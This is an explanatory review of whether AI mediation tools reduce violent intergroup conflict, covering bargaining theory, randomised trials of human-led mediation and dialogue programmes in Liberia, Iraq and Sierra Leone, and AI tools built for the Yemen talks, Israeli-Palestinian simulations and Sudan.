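# AI mediation tools and violent intergroup conflict: how they work and what they have achieved

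## How mediation can reduce violence, and what would show that it did

AI mediation tools are software that helps hostile groups, or the people mediating between them, to exchange views, find agreement or negotiate. Some analyse a conflict and advise negotiators, some consult thousands of people at once or chart where their opinions overlap, some draft statements that a divided group might endorse, and some join a live conversation to guide it. Researchers have measured effects on participation, agreement and some attitudes. The question throughout is whether any of these tools has been shown to affect violence, which is much harder to demonstrate.

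Violent intergroup conflict is organised or communal violence between groups that differ in ethnicity, religion, nationality or political allegiance. In mediation, a third party helps the parties to a conflict reach an agreement. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) includes the parties' consent in its definition and adds that nobody can impose a solution on them. Unlike direct negotiation between the parties, mediation brings in someone neutral to support them, as Mathen and Sharma (2025) put it in *Re-Programming Peace*.

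Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official. USIP's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* defines track 1.5 talks as those in which officials meet outside experts but speak unofficially, and track 2 talks as those in which no officials take part. The Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as track 2 and ended as track 1. The move from unofficial to official talks matters for mediation software because people in a track 2 workshop may agree on every line of a text without binding anyone who commands fighters. The practitioners whom USIP interviewed think unofficial talks work best when someone carries the results into the official process.

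Many of the newer tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write, summarise, translate and converse.

### Why groups fight when fighting is costly

A tool can only reduce violence by acting on something that causes it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is the best-known account of those causes in political science. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division they would end up with after fighting, and the paper asks what prevents such an agreement.

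Suppose groups A and B dispute a prize worth 100, the winner of a war takes all of it, and war costs each side 10. If both put A's chance of winning at 50%, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to A, and 40 to B as well. A prefers any share above 40 to fighting. B prefers any split that leaves it more than 40, which is any split giving A less than 60. So every division that gives A between 40 and 60 beats war for both. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is just the combined cost of the war. (The result assumes that neither side enjoys a gamble for its own sake.)

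Now suppose the two sides disagree about the odds. A believes its chance of winning is 70%, so it demands at least 70 − 10 = 60. B believes its own chance is 60%, so it demands at least 50. The demands add up to 110 but the prize is only 100, so no split satisfies both. At these costs, the two estimates have to sum to more than 120% to rule out a deal, so mild overconfidence on both sides still leaves room for one.

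Fearon argues that opponents don't simply share what they know because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and can gain by exaggerating or hiding it. If one side could get the other to lower its demands just by announcing that it would fight, it would make that announcement even if it were bluffing, and the other would learn nothing. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a plan built on it. Revealing the plan to the Russians might have spoiled it, and they had no reason to believe assurances of Japan's strength without it. A side can persuade its opponent with a signal that a bluffer would not want to send, such as mobilising troops, but such signals bring their own risk of war.

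Two sides can also agree on the odds and still fail to reach a deal because of a commitment problem, in which one of them would have reason to break the deal later. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to. Similarly, if whichever of A and B attacks first has a 65% chance of winning, each must receive at least 55 from peace to resist attacking, and the total is again 110. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often rules out every acceptable deal, and gives more weight to shifts in power. A group that expects to be weaker in a few years may fight now because it cannot trust a stronger rival to keep to today's terms.

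His remaining explanation for war is a stake that nobody can divide. He finds it the least convincing, because the two sides could in principle split almost anything by paying money, making concessions on other issues or taking turns. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle the two princes could have alternated, but that would have broken so many conventions that it was unworkable domestically. On this view, a stake is often indivisible because leaders' own followers would not accept dividing it. This gives public opinion a role it mostly lacks in the rest of the theory, and it is one place where a tool for finding out what followers would accept might matter.

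### What a mediator does, and what software could touch

A mediator carries information between the sides, proposes terms, builds trust and arranges guarantees.

Software is most easily suited to carrying information. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The plausible uses it lists include synthesising information, translating, exploring scenarios and monitoring a deal after it is signed. None of these removes the motive to bluff, and software can relay bluffs too. AI tools may help more when the sides' analysts have the same facts but reach different forecasts because war is complicated. A shared analysis could then narrow the gap without either side giving up a secret. Fearon recognises this source of disagreement but sets it aside because it falls outside strict rationality.

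Software can also propose terms. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an LLM mediator, a novice human mediator and no mediator in a simulated dispute over a basketball jersey. Human participants played the seller and another LLM played the angry buyer. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have stepped in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, the AI-mediated pairs also achieved somewhat more joint value than the human-mediated ones, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. In Fearon's terms, such proposals help when a bargaining range exists and the sides have not found it, but they cannot create one.

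Practitioners are wary of relying on AI to build trust. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), which grew out of round tables with mediators, officials and technology companies, describes a negotiation as above all a conversation in which enemies build a relationship, and warns that attempts to shortcut this process may do harm. Atalan and colleagues also leave trust-building to people. A program might still make trust easier to build, for instance by helping someone phrase a grievance so that the other side keeps listening.

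Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that talks to end civil wars fail for lack of enforcement, and seldom because the sides cannot find a compromise. Armies can go home with their weapons after a war between states, but the sides in a civil war have to merge into one state, so at some point they must disarm, and whoever disarms first can be destroyed. Changing the order of the steps does not remove this vulnerability. In Angola, the UNITA rebels refused to start demobilising until a UN force of 12,000 was in place. Walter writes that an outside power can credibly guarantee a settlement only if it has its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish a violator, and some way of showing that it will act, such as troops already stationed in the country.

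Software provides none of these, and a better-drafted agreement does not solve a commitment problem. Software can monitor a ceasefire line, but detecting violations earlier helps only if someone with troops or money responds.

*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) covers international crises from 1918 to 2001 and distinguishes three styles of mediation: facilitation (helping the sides communicate), formulation (proposing solutions) and manipulation (using leverage to push the sides towards a deal). Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the sides signed a formal agreement and on ending the crisis, while facilitation did the most to reduce tension lastingly. A literature survey from Sweden's expert group on aid, EBA (2017), similarly found that coercive mediation tends to bring agreements and reduce violence sooner, though the results are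 sometimes less durable. Today's AI tools fall under facilitation and formulation. If the older findings apply to them, which is uncertain, their benefit should appear in how long peace lasts, which takes years to observe.

### Armed organisations and communal violence

All of this treats each side as a single actor with a leader who can decide. Fearon states this assumption and sets aside leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer from it, although he considers them very important in practice. The assumption is acceptable for an army or a disciplined rebel movement. If the commanders order a halt, most of the shooting stops, whatever their fighters think of the enemy. Popular attitudes then affect the violence indirectly, by limiting which agreements the commanders dare to sign.

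In riots, cattle raids and revenge killings between neighbouring villages, there is often no one who can sign an agreement for a community and make its young men keep it. Whether violence spreads may depend on whether ordinary people believe a rumour or join a crowd, and on whether elders hand over a killer or hide him. A tool that changes attitudes can therefore affect violence more directly here than in a war between armies. But it has to reach the right people, and those willing to join a dialogue may not be the ones who would join a raid.

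There is a case for public consultation even in a war between organisations. United Nations guidance cautions mediators against assuming that armed parties represent the public, and notes that talking only with armed groups can encourage others to take up weapons to gain a place in the talks. Consultation might make a settlement more legitimate and durable, but it is unlikely to stop an offensive.

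### The outcome ladder

Claims that a tool "works" refer to very different results. It helps to arrange them by how close they come to violence itself.

| Rung | What a study might count | Why the next rung may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | People who joined, answered or voted | Volunteers may already favour peace |
| Agreement on text | Endorsements of a statement; signatures on an accord | Signatories may lack control over fighters, or fear betrayal |
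| Attitudes | Survey answers about trust, prejudice or compromise | Fear and pressure from one's own group can override private views |
| Behaviour | Trading, meeting, staying out of a riot | The people who change may not be the ones who kill |
| Violence | Attacks, deaths, people driven from home | |

The ladder ranks evidence, and peace does not have to pass through every rung. Two commanders who still hate each other can agree to a ceasefire that saves thousands of lives without any change in attitudes. But a result on a low rung is not enough to infer a result on a higher one.

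Walter's figures show a wide gap between drafting a ceasefire and ending a war. Of 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, 17 had formal peace talks, and 16 of those (94%) produced at least a draft ceasefire. Yet only about 20% of civil wars in the period ended in a negotiated settlement. Applying that rate to the 41 wars gives roughly eight settlements, so about half of the drafts did not end the war. A signed deal may be even weaker evidence of peace today. The *World Mediation Report 2026*, from CHS, a research centre in Doha, describes a move away from comprehensive settlements towards short-term stabilisation deals that struggle to bring lasting peace.

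The jersey experiment has the same problem on a smaller scale. After the AI mediator's messages, the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, a significant drop that did not occur with a human mediator or with no mediator. An LLM scored the emotions, and its anger scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters. Someone still walked away from 47.3% of the AI-mediated disputes, compared with 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human one. With 50 to 59 disputes per condition, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The study found a clear effect on feelings but was too small to show whether it changed the outcome, and these were disputes over a refund, with no violence involved.

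### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Violence that falls after a mediation might have fallen anyway, because the rains came or one side ran out of ammunition. To tell whether the mediation reduced it, researchers need a comparison group of similar places or people without the mediation, observed over the same period.

It is hard to find similar conflicts with and without mediation, because mediators and parties choose each other. The United Nations lists openness to a negotiated settlement among the main parties as the first and most important sign that mediation could succeed. Conflicts that get a mediator are therefore likely to be nearer to settling than those that do not, so a simple comparison will overstate the mediator's effect. This selection effect can also run the other way, if mediators rush to the worst crises. Walter's finding that talks always succeeded when an outside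 power agreed to enforce the terms is open to the same doubt, since outside powers may prefer to guarantee deals that already look likely to hold. Selection also affects comparisons of online tools, because people who log on to talk to the enemy differ from people who would never do so. Comparing the two groups is therefore weak evidence of what the conversation did.

Researchers can address this with a randomised trial. They list willing villages or individuals, randomly choose which get the programme first, and compare the two groups afterwards. With enough villages or individuals, the groups differ only in the programme and by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large the chance differences are likely to be. Such trials have been run on some mediation and dialogue programmes led by people without AI.

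Randomised trials can detect changes in survey answers more easily than changes in killings, because everyone in a trial can answer a survey but killings are rare. If one village in fifty suffers a killing in a given year, a one-year trial with 100 villages in each group would have, on average, two such villages per group. A programme that halved the risk would reduce that to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers would need far more villages, many years, or a more common measure, such as assaults and threats. A single war between two armies cannot be randomised, so the best available evidence is a careful reconstruction of who decided what and why, compared with what happened in similar wars without the tool.

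## What mediation and dialogue without AI have done to violence

The results of mediation and dialogue without AI show what AI tools could reasonably be expected to achieve. The evidence on wars between armies comes from statistical comparisons of many conflicts, while some of the evidence on violence between neighbours comes from randomised trials. One programme, in rural Liberia, measurably reduced violence. Several others improved how people treated each other, but there was no sign that violence fell.

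### Mediated wars

Few wars ended in an agreement during the Cold War. Tombe, Berlin and Sisk (2025) put the share at 8%, while Walter's figure for civil wars in roughly the same decades is about 20%, so the estimate depends heavily on what is counted. Mediators made more attempts in the 1990s than from 1945 to 1990, and between 1991 and 1994 at least seven major conflicts ended in comprehensive agreements, including those in El Salvador and Cambodia. But the superpowers were also abandoning many of their local allies in those years, so the timing alone does not show that mediation ended the wars.

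Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, studied international crises from 1918 to 2001 and argued that mediation initially helps the sides find terms that both accept, but that the agreement can be less durable than one they would have reached alone. This is because the mediator's influence fades and the sides' demands change over time.

The bargaining example from Fearon's theory shows how this can happen. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war is worth 40 to A. Suppose B overrates its chances and will not accept less than 70. That leaves 30 for A, so A would rather fight. A mediator then promises A aid worth 15 for as long as A keeps the peace, which raises the value of peace to 45, and A signs. When the aid stops a few years later, A is left with 30 while war is still worth 40, so the fighting can start again. Without the aid, the sides would have reached a deal only if B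 had lowered its demand, and that deal would not have depended on outside money.

Researchers have not settled whether mediation makes peace last longer. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) call studies of its long-term effects scarce and often ambiguous. They contrast Beardsley, who found that mediation lowers the risk of renewed fighting for the first few years, with Werner (1999), who found no effect on how long peace lasts. Chen, Lyu and Flint (2024), in *Mediating post-Civil War Peace*, still call the durability of mediated peace after civil wars contentious. They argue that agreements last longer when a third party helps both design and carry out the settlement, because its continued presence eases the commitment problem.

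The kind of mediation also seems to matter. Beardsley's later book, *The Mediation Dilemma*, finds the trade-off starkest when mediators use heavy-handed leverage. Groups of mediators and intergovernmental organisations also do relatively poorly at securing long-term peace. Lasting peace is most likely when there is a single mediator and the opponents can wait for terms they will have their own reasons to keep. A study of civil wars summarised in Peace Science Digest similarly finds that a mediator's material power helps most in getting agreements signed, while its credibility with the sides helps most in making peace last.

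### How the choice of cases distorts the comparison

Mediators and warring parties choose each other, and this selection can badly distort all of these comparisons. Suppose that 50 of 100 wars are between exhausted armies. Each of these wars has a 60% chance of stopping within a year, and each of the others has a 20% chance, with or without a mediator. If mediators enter 40 of the exhausted wars and 10 of the others, 26 of the 50 mediated wars stop (24 + 2), or 52%, compared with 14 of the 50 unmediated wars (6 + 8), or 28%. Mediation then appears to raise the chance of stopping by 24 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

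Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the length of a war or the balance of forces, but they find it much harder to adjust for how tired the commanders are or what they intend.

Beardsley's result is less exposed to this problem than a single comparison would be. If mediators picked easy cases, mediated peace should look better in both the short and the long run, and if they picked hard ones, it should look worse in both. Neither pattern explains a benefit that later reverses. One possibility is that some parties accept a mediator because they want a pause in which to rearm. They would have paused and then fought again anyway, but both the pause and the relapse would be attributed to the mediator. So the short-run benefit is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and mediators may not have caused all of the later relapses.

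### Training in dispute resolution in Liberia

Randomised trials avoid this problem, but researchers can run them only where there are many similar places to compare. Civil wars between 1989 and 2003 displaced most of Liberia's population. Afterwards, land disputes were common and the courts reached few people. Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014), in *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?*, studied a campaign there that taught residents to negotiate their own disputes and mediate their neighbours'. They randomly assigned 86 of 246 towns to receive it.

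Two facilitators ran eight day-long sessions for groups of about 35 people, spread over two months so that trainees could practise in between. The campaign trained more than 12,000 people, about 15% of adults. In an earlier draft of the article, Blattman and colleagues (2013) add that the facilitators lived in the towns for two to four months and won the residents' trust. They also link the training to bargaining theory. The training was meant to reduce private information, keep people talking when they got angry, and lead them to bargains both sides would want to keep without a court to enforce them.

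The researchers surveyed nearly 5,500 people about a year after the training and returned three years after it. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, summarises both sets of results in *Preserving Peace in Rural Liberia through Alternative Dispute Resolution*. After one year, fewer land disputes remained unresolved, and disputes were 5.1 percentage points less likely to lead to the destruction of property, compared with 19% in the untrained towns. After three years, the trained towns no longer resolved more disputes than the others, but their disputes were less violent. The share of land disputes that involved threats, property destruction or violence against a person was 19 percentage points, or 41%, lower, which implies roughly 27% of disputes instead of 46%.

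These effects are large and at or near the top rung of the outcome ladder, because the measure combines attacks on people with threats and damage. They rest on what residents told interviewers, and trained people may have learned not to admit to violence. Blattman and colleagues reply that residents also reported unwelcome results. After one year, the share reporting witch hunts was 3.8% in the trained towns and 1.5% elsewhere, although after three years witch hunts had fallen by more than 70%. Violent strikes and protests rose by 1.6 percentage points. If these are shares of towns, that rise is only one or two towns out of 86, so it is a warning rather than a reliable estimate. The draft suggests that the training encouraged young people to challenge their elders.

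Villagers with political connections felt their property was safer, while poorer and less connected villagers felt slightly less secure. J-PAL estimates that the program cost $1.2 million and prevented 1,269 violent acts, or about $946 per act prevented.

### Contact between groups

The Liberian campaign taught people how to handle a quarrel. A larger body of research studies intergroup contact, or interaction between members of different groups, as a way to reduce prejudice. In the classic theory, contact works when people cooperate as equals towards a common goal with the approval of their authorities. Lowe (2025), in *Has intergroup contact delivered*, calls it arguably the most studied and best supported kind of programme against prejudice, but notes that scholars still disagree about it. Studies with striking results are also more likely to be published, which can make the field look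 more successful than it is.

A football league in northern Iraq came close to the ideal conditions for contact between groups. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) reports an experiment with 42 amateur Christian teams after the Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes. Mousa randomly assigned each team to receive either Muslim or Christian extra players, and the teams then played together for two months. Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to accept a mixed team for the next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. This was partly because teams stayed together, but 15% of the mixed teams had also recruited new Muslim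 players from outside.

Mousa found no detectable change off the field. Every player received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city a 40-minute drive away, and an invitation to a mixed social evening. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or attend the evening. They blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before, and felt no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours. Mousa points out that driving to Mosul takes more time and money, and causes more anxiety, than voting for an acquaintance. The trial, which did not measure violence, shows that getting on with particular Muslims was not enough to change how these players treated strangers, but not that contact can never do so.

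Trials elsewhere are no more encouraging about prejudice. *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (Scacco and Warren, 2018) reports a randomised experiment with 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city prone to riots. Some took a vocational course, in mixed or single-religion classes, and others took no course. After sixteen weeks prejudice had not changed. Men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but the researchers attributed this to the single-religion classes, where men discriminated more than those who took no course. Grouping young men by religion may have increased discrimination in a way that mixed classes did not. Dartmouth's *Reducing Prejudice in War Zones Proves Challenging* (2024) reports that prolonged contact on a vocational course in Kandahar also left local people's attitudes to displaced Afghans unchanged.

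Unstructured contact between groups can make things worse. In an experiment in Kabul, described in *Imagined vs. Actual "Others"* (Condra, Isaqzadeh and Linardi, 2016), Dari-speaking day labourers could give part of their earnings to a hospital. Some heard that the hospital was in a Dari-speaking province, and others that it was in a Pashtun one. Some of those in the Pashtun-hospital group waited only with other Dari speakers, and some waited among Pashtuns. The labourers gave about as much to the Pashtun hospital as to the other one when no Pashtuns were present, but 25% less when they were. The published version, *Casual Contact and Ethnic Bias* (Condra and Linardi, 2019), reports that among those who did not speak the other group's language, giving fell the longer they waited. The two groups had no shared task or guidance on how to interact. The experiment measured generosity during a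 single wait, which is very different from violence.

In a survey experiment in Accra, Ghana, Bollen's *The (Spatial) Ties that Bind* found that casual contact could make people more helpful across ethnic lines when they kept meeting the same individuals. Repeated meetings gave them reason to expect that favours would be returned and bad behaviour punished.

### Reconciliation in Sierra Leone

Much of the violence in Sierra Leone's civil war (1991 to 2002), which was not mainly ethnic, was between people who knew each other. A local organisation called Fambul Tok ("Family Talk") brought victims and perpetrators together in clusters of about ten villages. After months of preparation, each cluster held a two-day bonfire ceremony at which victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases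 individual well-being* (Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, 2016) evaluated the programme with 2,383 people in 200 villages. Half of the 100 clusters were randomly assigned to receive it, and those with the earliest ceremonies were last surveyed 31 months afterwards.

People in the villages with ceremonies forgave more, had more friends to turn to and contributed more to schools and other shared facilities. The increase in forgiveness was about 30% as large as the decrease associated with having had a relative killed. But their mental health suffered. J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone* reports signs of clinical post-traumatic stress disorder in 11% of people in the programme and 8% of those outside it. Depression and anxiety also worsened, and the harm lasted as long as the benefits.

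*Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* (Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports the results for conflict itself. Crimes and local conflicts did not fall systematically, and people were no less likely to expect that they or their neighbours would fight in a future rebellion. Chiefs resolved more of the disputes, and friends and family resolved fewer. The ceremonies therefore improved attitudes and everyday cooperation for years, but there was no sign that they reduced conflict. The trial had 50 clusters in each group, so it could have missed a modest fall.

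### What the programmes had in common

The programmes in Liberia, Iraq and Sierra Leone all relied on people with local standing. Community leaders recruited the Liberian trainees, Christian leaders endorsed the Iraqi football league, and Fambul Tok asked the chiefs of every village in Sierra Leone for consent before it began. Participants also met repeatedly, or prepared for months, with trained or respected people available to help. The labourers in the Kabul waiting room had no backing from local leaders, no repeated meetings or long preparation, and no trained or respected people to help them.

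The trials can't establish that these features make a programme work, because they tested each programme as a whole, and the Iraqi and Sierra Leonean programmes had the same features without a measured fall in violence. One part of the Liberian trial did vary the amount of training, and violent land disputes fell by a further 1.9 percentage points where the campaign aimed to train 25% of residents instead of 15%.

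A more likely reason for Liberia's result is that the training dealt directly with the quarrels that were turning violent. The reconciliation and football programs worked on relationships in general, so they could affect violence only by improving those relationships. With so few trials this is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason to ask which decisions or quarrels an AI tool is supposed to change, as well as whether its users like each other more afterward.

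### How large a trial would have to be

The Liberian researchers could detect an effect partly because land disputes, threats and damaged property are common. Killings are not. A standard formula gives the number of villages needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the share of villages that suffer the event without the programme and p<sub>2</sub> the share with it. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Suppose a programme halves the yearly risk of an event.

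| What the trial counts | Without the programme | With the programme | Villages needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any killing within one year | 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| Any killing within five years | 9.6% | 4.9% | about 470 |
| Any serious assault within one year | 20% | 10% | about 200 |

Following a programme for five years makes its effect on killings much easier to detect, if the effect lasts that long. Counting assaults instead of killings helps even more, but researchers then have to assume that whatever reduces assaults also reduces killings.

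Even these numbers are optimistic, because they treat each village as independent. Blattman and colleagues recount in their draft that in 2010 the murder of a girl in one of Liberia's untrained villages set off ethnic riots across the county. When violence spreads like that, a hundred villages may in effect supply one observation. A programme that prevented the first murder could protect both trained and untrained villages, and comparing the two groups would miss that benefit.

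Cost is another obstacle. The Liberian campaign cost about $14,000 per trained town, so training 2,300 towns would cost about $32 million, not including a survey. Software could make a trial of that size affordable, but only if it worked without facilitators living in each town for months.

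## Software that analyses conflicts and advises negotiators

Some AI tools serve only the mediator, and the parties may never see them. One program sorts years of meeting notes, another simulates a population, and a chatbot answers questions about whom to approach first. Such software can reduce violence only if a mediator reads the output, acts differently because of it, and gets a different response from people who control fighters. Researchers have mostly studied the quality of the output, and this evidence falls below even the lowest rung of the outcome ladder.

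### Reading the notes of the Yemen talks

One of the few tools built on records of real peace talks was built for mediators working on the war in Yemen. Their team had been running track 1.5 and track 2 talks since 2016, in support of the UN envoy. The parties kept splitting and changing position, and the mediators could no longer tell whether the talks were making progress. *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter, 2022) describes the software developed to help them. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, paid for the work and supplied the data.

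The data were about 178,000 words of notes on 14 sessions held in 2018 and 2019. A notetaker from the mediation team recorded in Arabic who spoke, in what order, and their main arguments, and a professional translated the notes into English. A program then turned the translation into a spreadsheet with one row per comment, showing the speaker, party, month and year. The spreadsheet alone let the mediators find all of a party's recorded comments from a given period.

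The next step was to sort the comments by topic. The mediators had a list of 18 issues, such as natural resources and the status of the South, and sorting the notes by hand had taken several researchers weeks. They gave each issue keywords, which for the South included "independence", "autonomy" and "reparations". A search for those exact words would miss comments that made the same point in other words, so the program also looked for related words. It used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (here 300), learned from Wikipedia and news articles so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. To compare two words, the program treated their lists as arrows and calculated the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It counted words as related if the cosine was at least 0.4, and raised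 this threshold to up to 0.6 when a search brought in more than 1,000 words. The mediators checked the results and adjusted the keywords over several rounds.

A list of topics drawn up by mediators reflects what they already consider important, so a second tool looked for topics without one, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method starts with a table that has a row for each comment and a column for each word, with high values for words that are common in that comment but rare elsewhere. It then searches for a small number of word groups that, mixed in different proportions, roughly reproduce every row. A comment might be mostly a group around "army" and "weapons", with a little of a group around "president" and "council". The researchers tried between 5 and 30 groups and named each one after reading its top words and most typical comments. Disarmament, representation and the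 role of the UN emerged as separate topics, although the mediators could have filed each under one of their existing headings.

The most ambitious tool was designed to measure how far apart the parties were. It used BERT, an early language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence. For each issue, the program averaged these representations over everything each party had said, then compared the averages. Line graphs showed each party's distance from the average of the four main parties, and heat maps showed the distance between each pair. The heat maps were necessary because two parties can be equally far from the average but in opposite directions.

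These distances are the least reliable part of the project. They measure how similar the parties' language is, on the assumption that similar language means similar positions. But a delegate who accepts a presidential council and one who rejects it may use nearly the same words. There was also too little text for stable estimates. When the researchers varied 10% of a party's text, its estimated position shifted by about as much as the distance between parties. They advise mediators to use the graphs only as a prompt to go back to the notes.

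The parties seemed to move closer together between 2018 and 2019, though the researchers recommend checking this against the transcripts. Some of the change might be due to the amount of text, since the notes contain about twice as many words per issue for 2019 as for 2018. Averages based on little text are erratic, which can make two parties with identical views look far apart. Measured gaps can therefore shrink as text accumulates, even if no party has changed its views.

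Distances were also smaller when the second tool chose the topics. Arana-Catania and colleagues suggest that organising the talks around those topics might make consensus easier to find. But the tool groups comments that share words, so those comments would tend to look alike on a measure of language anyway.

These weaknesses matter because people wanted to use the results to measure whether the talks were having an impact. That was the immediate reaction of the Foreign Office's mediation support unit when the mediators showed them the tool. Even a perfect version would measure only what delegates chose to say in the room, and the researchers point out that delegates posture and hide their real limits.

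The mediators were positive about the project. They met the researchers every two weeks during development and gave detailed feedback in April 2022. The team's leader said that the topics the software found "generally matched how we understood things to be at the time". This suggests that the topics were accurate, but also that the team learned little from them. The clearest gain was the time saved on sorting. The mediators also thought that they could use the results to set agendas and to warn the parties which issues would be hardest. They trusted the tools largely because they had helped to build them, and the researchers are not sure that a team given the finished software would share that trust.

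The talks were suspended around the time the project ended, so the mediators had not used the tools on new sessions when the study came out. Nobody compared teams with and without the software. Yemen reached a fragile peace deal in early 2022, but the study does not link it to the tools.

Some of the technical problems would be easier to solve today, because a current LLM can read all of the notes at once and tell acceptance from refusal. But the older tools have the practical advantage of running on an ordinary computer, so a team does not have to send confidential notes to an outside company.

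### Simulated populations and ripe moments

Unlike the Yemen tools, which describe what people have said, simulations are meant to predict what people would do. In an agent-based model, a programmer creates many simulated people, gives each one attitudes and rules for reacting to others, and lets them interact. The programmer can then change one thing, such as a policy or a public message, run the model again and compare the results.

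The best-known attempt to apply this to a current war is a model of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict by the company CulturePulse, under contract with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Greek Reporter (2023), drawing on a WIRED article, described a planned "digital twin" with a virtual counterpart for each of the 15 million people in Israel and the Palestinian territories, including their religious beliefs and ethical values. Lane, speaking for the company, said that no single AI system could solve the conflict but that a twin could help explore possible solutions.

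There is no sign that UNDP received a usable result. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) reports that the contract was worth $113,000 and ended in December 2023. A UNDP spokesperson called it an exploratory exercise, said that the analysis had not progressed because of the war, and denied that UNDP had used CulturePulse's technology. The Bureau found no record of the project on UNDP's transparency portal, and CulturePulse did not answer its questions. However, the website mythos.one describes a digital twin with roughly 15 million agents that CulturePulse developed for the United Nations. Both accounts could be true if the company built a model that UNDP never used. UNDP did publish a background paper that used the company's models, *Simulating Sustainable Societies* (2024), but it covers Northern Ireland, the Balkans and South Sudan.

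One of CulturePulse's founders has claimed that its model is 95% accurate at predicting human behaviour. That figure means little without a list of the predictions and a simple rule to compare them with. If serious violence breaks out in one week out of twenty, a forecaster who always predicts calm will be right 95% of the time but will miss every outbreak. Testing peace proposals is harder still, because the model has to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried.

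Project Didi, an Israeli start-up, has the narrower aim of spotting when a deal might become acceptable. It builds on the theory of "ripeness", according to which talks succeed when both sides lose confidence in winning and see a way out at about the same time. This fits the bargaining account of war, in which overconfidence on both sides can leave no split that both would accept. Didi's developers first trained a language model on language from the years before the 1998 Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, then adapted it to Israeli and Palestinian news. Guarguaglini reports in *The ‘ripeness theory’ to promote peace in Israel and Palestine by Didi* that it covers 60 Hebrew and 30 Arabic sources.

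One successful peace process is a weak basis for learning what ripeness looks like, since some of the language will be specific to Northern Ireland. The theory also requires both sides to be ready, but in late 2024 the Palestinian half of the model was not yet in use. News coverage might show that the public is tiring of a war, but is less likely to show what an armed group's commanders privately expect. The Bureau cites critics of the theory who say ripe moments tend to come when people are exhausted, which can lead to deals that leave the causes of the violence in place.

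Other projects give a language model records of past peace processes. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* used records of peace negotiations to explore possible settlements between Russia and Ukraine. Akord.ai, a chatbot from the organisation Conflict Dynamics International, draws on 1,500 documents about Sudan, with a focus on earlier peace agreements. Its makers want to help young Sudanese who have had no access to such knowledge, and they have made the training data public.

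Akord.ai's recommendations reflect its parent organisation's preference for power-sharing and compromise. But Jonas Horner, who has worked on Sudanese negotiations, told the Bureau that armed groups fighting for a share of power contributed to the current war. A library of past agreements contains many that failed, and the Bureau reports that a chatbot of this kind tends to recommend approaches that have already failed and gives only shallow answers about why they did. The tool is meant for people who don't know the history well enough to allow for this.

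### What mediators want from analysis

Atalan and colleagues describe a workshop that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, held with the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar. Participants said that mediators were under the most pressure from the number of actors in a conflict and from fragmented information. The Yemen team had much the same problem. Mediation teams are often small and short of time, with little secure analytical support.

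Their main worries about AI were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. These risks are serious because a party can leave the talks if its private concessions reach the other side or a summary misstates its position. An error rate that a company would accept in its internal paperwork could therefore end a negotiation. The parties can also use AI to prepare their own side, and a mediator can do little to prevent this.

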